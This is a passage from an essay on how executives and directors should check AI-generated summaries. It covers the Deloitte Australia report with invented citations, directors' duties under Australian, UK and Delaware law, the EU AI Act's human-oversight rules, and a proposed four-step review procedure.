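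Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, had found the errors. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, recounts that Rudge noticed a book attributed to a law professor he knew of, but he had never heard of the book and its title was outside her field. A journalist later asked the department about a quotation from a federal judge, which the report cited to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that had no such paragraphs.

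In a letter to Australia's Department of Finance, Deloitte (2025) explained that just before delivering the report, its staff had used AI to complete and format the citations and to shorten an existing summary of the court case. Deloitte later corrected errors in the shortened summary too.

#### Which checks failed?

According to an earlier letter, Deloitte had trained its staff to review AI output against the source materials, and they did review it but corrected only some of the errors. Six weeks later, in a letter of apology from its chief executive, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The first account suggests that the check was weak, so a company would need a better method. If the check was missing, as the second account suggests, it would need better enforcement.

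The client had also checked the footnotes. Three days before the report was due, an email from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) listed 12 formatting faults, including nine broken links and three problems with page numbers. After the press coverage, officials looked up each reference and marked several "Unable to find". They could have done this in July, but the earlier check was for formatting, and someone can repair a link without checking whether the source supports the claim.

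Officials also should have been told more about Deloitte's use of AI, which would have given them more reason to be suspicious. In September, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) wrote to Deloitte that it had approved AI only for analysing computer code, and that nobody had told it that AI caused the errors. It added that Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI. The department asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, and CFO Dive reports that Deloitte refunded over A$97,000, or about 22% of the original price.

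#### Did the errors affect a decision?

There is no public evidence that they did. Deloitte maintains that the corrections left its findings and recommendations unchanged. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' page for the report, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), records another round of corrections in February 2026 and says the department has begun work on the urgent actions the review identified. Much of the review rested on computer code, interviews and internal documents, so an invented law book may not have affected its main conclusions.

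Rudge was less willing to separate the references from the argument. HCAMag's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse* reports him saying that the new version had replaced single fake references with five or more real ones, and says this suggests the original claims had no clear basis in evidence. One of Deloitte's proposed corrections supports him. It replaced a non-existent article on lessons from the social security system with a real article by the same author about the office of the Australian Information Commissioner. If the writers had taken their point from the real article, they would hardly have cited it under the other title. Their point may still have been right, but the footnote gave the department no evidence for it.

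The case is good evidence that the people who prepared the report relied too much on AI, but weak evidence about the officials who used it. The error was also an invented source rather than an omission, and Rudge could question the source because its title was on the page.

### What must directors read for themselves?

Under company law in all three places, whether directors have met their duties depends more on how they reached a decision than on how it turned out. An executive who approves a launch that fails has not necessarily broken the law, and a director can breach a duty of care even if the company loses nothing. The standards differ in how much directors must do themselves.

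#### Australia

In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Healey* (2011), the Federal Court of Australia considered the accounts of Centro, a group that owned shopping centres. One of its 2007 annual reports classified about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term and failed to disclose guarantees of about US$1.75 billion. Another misclassified about A$500 million. The directors approved both sets of accounts.

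The judge found that the directors had breached their duty of care, although he described them as intelligent, experienced and conscientious, and nobody had suggested that they were dishonest. He held that directors can delegate the preparation of accounts, but that each director must read and understand the accounts before approving them, compare them with what they know about the company, and ask about anything that doesn't fit. The Centro directors knew, or should have known, about the debts. In a later judgment, the court fined the chief executive A$30,000 and banned the finance chief from managing companies for two years, but did not fine or ban the non-executive directors.

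The directors also argued that the borrowing information was lost in a very large pack of board papers. According to Clayton Utz's *What does the Centro case mean for directors?*, the court answered that a board "can control the information it receives" and may need to take more time over it. The court added that volume might be an excuse for missing something in less significant documents, but not in financial statements.

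This ruling settles fairly clearly what directors must do before approving accounts, although it predates today's language models. Directors who approved accounts after reading only a summary would have skipped the reading the court required, whether an AI or a person wrote the summary. Their duties are much less clear for a 120-page market report. The law does not require each director to approve such a report, and the court's remark about less significant documents leaves some room for summaries.

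The Healey standard would also do little to expose a missing caveat. The Centro directors could have caught the error because they already knew about the debts. The executive with the market report could compare its summary with everything she knows and still not discover that the trial customers got the product free.

#### The United Kingdom

Section 174 of the Companies Act 2006 requires a director to exercise the care, skill and diligence of a reasonably diligent person with the knowledge and experience expected of someone in the director's role, plus any further knowledge and experience the director actually has. The role therefore sets a minimum standard, which personal expertise can raise. For example, if a director has built language models professionally and knows that they omit caveats, a court might expect her to ask questions that it would not expect from a colleague without that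 background.

British directors can delegate, but they must supervise the people they delegate to and know enough about the business to do so. The High Court set out these duties, which do not mention AI, in *Re Barings plc (No 5)* (1999), after one trader's hidden losses had destroyed a bank.

How directors' duties apply to the use of AI is so far a matter of opinion. *Equipping Governance Professionals to Lead AI Conversations* (Dotto, 2026) reports on 16 discussions among 61 people for the Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland, a professional body. The participants agreed that directors cannot accept AI output passively and that failing to use AI might be negligent in complex situations. They disagreed about whether directors need to understand the technology or can leave that to experts.

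The same project surveyed about 100 governance professionals. When it asked who would be legally accountable for an AI-related disclosure error, 29 answers named the board, 28 management, 13 the chief executive and 9 the vendor. Dotto describes accountability as "overwhelmingly anchored in the board", but only 37% of the 79 answers named the board. The people who advise boards evidently disagree about who would be accountable.

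#### Delaware

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, which has the most explicit law on when directors may rely on others. Section 141(e) of its General Corporation Law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on company records or on reports from officers, employees and board committees. It also protects reliance on any other person whom the company chose with reasonable care, if the directors reasonably believe the matter is within that person's expertise.

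The legal protection for directors who rely on reports has limits. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union agreed to sell the company after a two-hour meeting. They relied on a 20-minute talk by the chairman, Jerome Van Gorkom, and had not read the sale agreement. Delaware's Supreme Court held that his talk did not count as a report they could rely on, partly because he did not know the agreement's essential terms.

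An officer who reads a market report, summarises it with AI help and presents the result is probably giving the board an ordinary officer's report. An officer who passes on an AI summary without opening the market report looks more like Van Gorkom. A director who puts the board papers into ChatGPT at home is in a different position, because no officer presented that summary and a chatbot isn't obviously a "person" with expertise. These are my inferences from the statute and the case, and a court might disagree.

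Delaware law also limits directors' financial risk from carelessness. Courts generally require gross negligence for liability, and companies can adopt a charter provision that spares directors from paying damages for a breach of the duty of care alone.

| | Settled | Open for AI summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Directors must read and understand the accounts they approve | How far a summary can replace a less important paper |
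| United Kingdom | The role sets a minimum standard and expertise can raise it | What a reasonably diligent director would check |
| Delaware | Good-faith reliance on officers and well-chosen experts protects directors | Whether a chatbot that a director consults alone counts |

### What do professional bodies advise?

Guidance from professional bodies is stricter than most boards' own rules, and many boards have none. The Australian Institute of Company Directors tells directors not to substitute AI summaries or analysis for their own review of board papers, according to its article *Using AI on board papers* (Bolton, 2026). The guidance is not law, but a court could consider it when deciding what a careful director would do.

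In Pinsent Masons' *AI ‘can be a governance enabler’ for company secretaries*, however, the governance adviser Gary Gray suggests using AI to condense long board papers into clear summaries, with human oversight and, for minutes, a check for accuracy before anyone circulates them. His advice is compatible with the institute's if directors use the summary to find their way around the papers, but not if they receive only the summary, because then nobody on the board can carry out the review that the institute expects.

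Bolton also quotes Valeska Bloch, a partner at the law firm Allens, who warns that directors who adopt an AI's recommendation without applying their own judgement may not be acting with reasonable care. She adds that if AI can materially improve directors' analysis, their duty to inform themselves may come to require using it in certain situations. Her first point follows closely from existing cases. Her second is a prediction that would be hard to prove in court today, since nobody has shown that boards make better decisions when they read AI summaries.

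Rules that require a person to check AI content are fairly common. In Dotto's survey, 46 of 73 respondents said their organisation had one. But Deloitte Australia had one too, so it is more useful to ask what the rule requires the person to do. Directors of Telstra, the Australian telecoms company, had to complete training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically before they were given an AI tool for finding and connecting information in board papers. Bolton reports no test of whether the training made them better at catching errors.

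### What does Article 14 of the EU AI Act require?

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the article calls automation bias, particularly when the system provides information or recommendations for human decisions.

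The duty falls on providers, the companies that develop such systems or sell them under their own names. Article 26 separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An executive who trusted a summary too much would not personally breach either article.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems are not yet in force. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems with uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

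Most boardroom summaries will fall outside Article 14 of the EU AI Act, because the Act classifies systems as high-risk mainly by their purpose, not by how much money depends on them. Its list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement. Summarizing a market report is not on the list, even if a company is about to spend $100 million based on the summary. Recruitment includes evaluating job applicants, so an AI assessment of candidates for chief executive could be covered. A company that repurposed a general chatbot to make that assessment might even take on a provider's duties.

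Awareness of automation bias may also achieve little. The shoppers in Wang and colleagues' experiment were sceptical of AI summaries but still moved towards the summaries' verdicts. The requirements to interpret and override the output look more useful, if the person has time and another source of information.

### Can oversight rules assign blame without improving decisions?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher on technology and government, examined 41 policies that give people a role in overseeing government algorithms. He found evidence suggesting that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. He also found that the policies still make a flawed system look safe enough to adopt, and that when it fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the error.

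Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. He also wants the public to be able to review both the justification and the evidence before the system goes into use. He does not conclude that agencies should let algorithms decide alone.

Defenders of oversight can reply that people do sometimes catch errors, particularly when they are good at the task and can see the sources. Removing their duty to check would leave the errors in place and might leave nobody responsible for them. Article 14 also partly addresses Green's criticism by requiring providers to design systems for oversight, although a company could satisfy the wording with a warning that nobody reads.

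I find Green's objection more convincing for junior staff than for directors. Suppose a company tells an analyst to verify 40 AI briefs in an afternoon and disciplines her when one proves wrong. The rule lets the company blame her for a job she could not have done properly. Directors can choose the tool, extend the deadline, shorten the board papers or pay for a second reader, so holding them responsible puts pressure on people who can fix the problem. Green's demand for evidence applies to both groups, and few companies could meet it.

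### A procedure for a major decision

The following procedure takes time, so a company should keep it for decisions where an error would be expensive. Suppose it costs $3,000 in staff time per brief and catches 60% of serious errors. If an error would cost $2 million, the procedure pays for itself when more than one brief in 400 contains a serious error. For a $20,000 error, more than one brief in four would have to contain one.

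1. Before opening the AI brief, the executive writes down her current view, how sure she is, and what she would need to know to change her mind. For the product launch, she might write that she favours it if customers will pay and the company can get a licence within six months. This gives her something to compare the brief with, and lets the company see later whether the brief changed her decision. The step has partial experimental support, because cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance in the experiment on meals, though without a clear gain in overall accuracy.

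2. A colleague who did not write the brief or the proposal compares the brief with its source. He should read the source first and note its main findings, because someone who starts from the brief will tend to look only for what it mentions. For each important claim, he records the page that supports it and any condition attached to it. He also needs to know the subject, as Rudge did. This step has indirect support from Irons and colleagues' experiment on access to sources, but researchers have not tested a colleague checking a brief on an executive's behalf.

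3. The same colleague lists the evidence against the brief's conclusion that the brief leaves out, and the executive reads the list before she decides. If the brief recommends a launch, the list would include the free trial on page 87. If it recommends dropping the product, the list would contain the missing reasons to continue. The only support comes from the study of company filings, where restoring missing context reversed some of the changed decisions, but AI models stood in for the readers.

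4. Every few months, someone audits a random sample of past briefs against their sources. The sample should include briefs on rejected proposals, because the company will never learn from sales that those were wrong. If 5% of briefs have a serious omission, a sample of 30 has about a 79% chance of including at least one. If 1% do, the chance is only 26%, so 30 clean briefs would not prove that the tool is safe for the largest decisions. No experiment has shown that such audits improve later decisions. The nearest support is a small study in which people who had seen an aid fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly.

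Researchers do not seem to have tested the four steps together. If a group makes the decision, its members should write down their views separately before they meet. Discussion made executives less optimistic in the Nvidia experiment, but it can't restore what a shared brief omits, so the person who read the source should attend.

The audit may also conflict with a company's legal advice. Dotto found organisations designing their records around the risk of having to hand them over in a lawsuit, for instance by deleting AI-generated material within 72 hours. A company that deletes its AI briefs after every meeting can't audit them, and would find it harder to prove that its directors had taken care. It could instead keep the final brief, the source and the colleague's list, and delete only the drafts.
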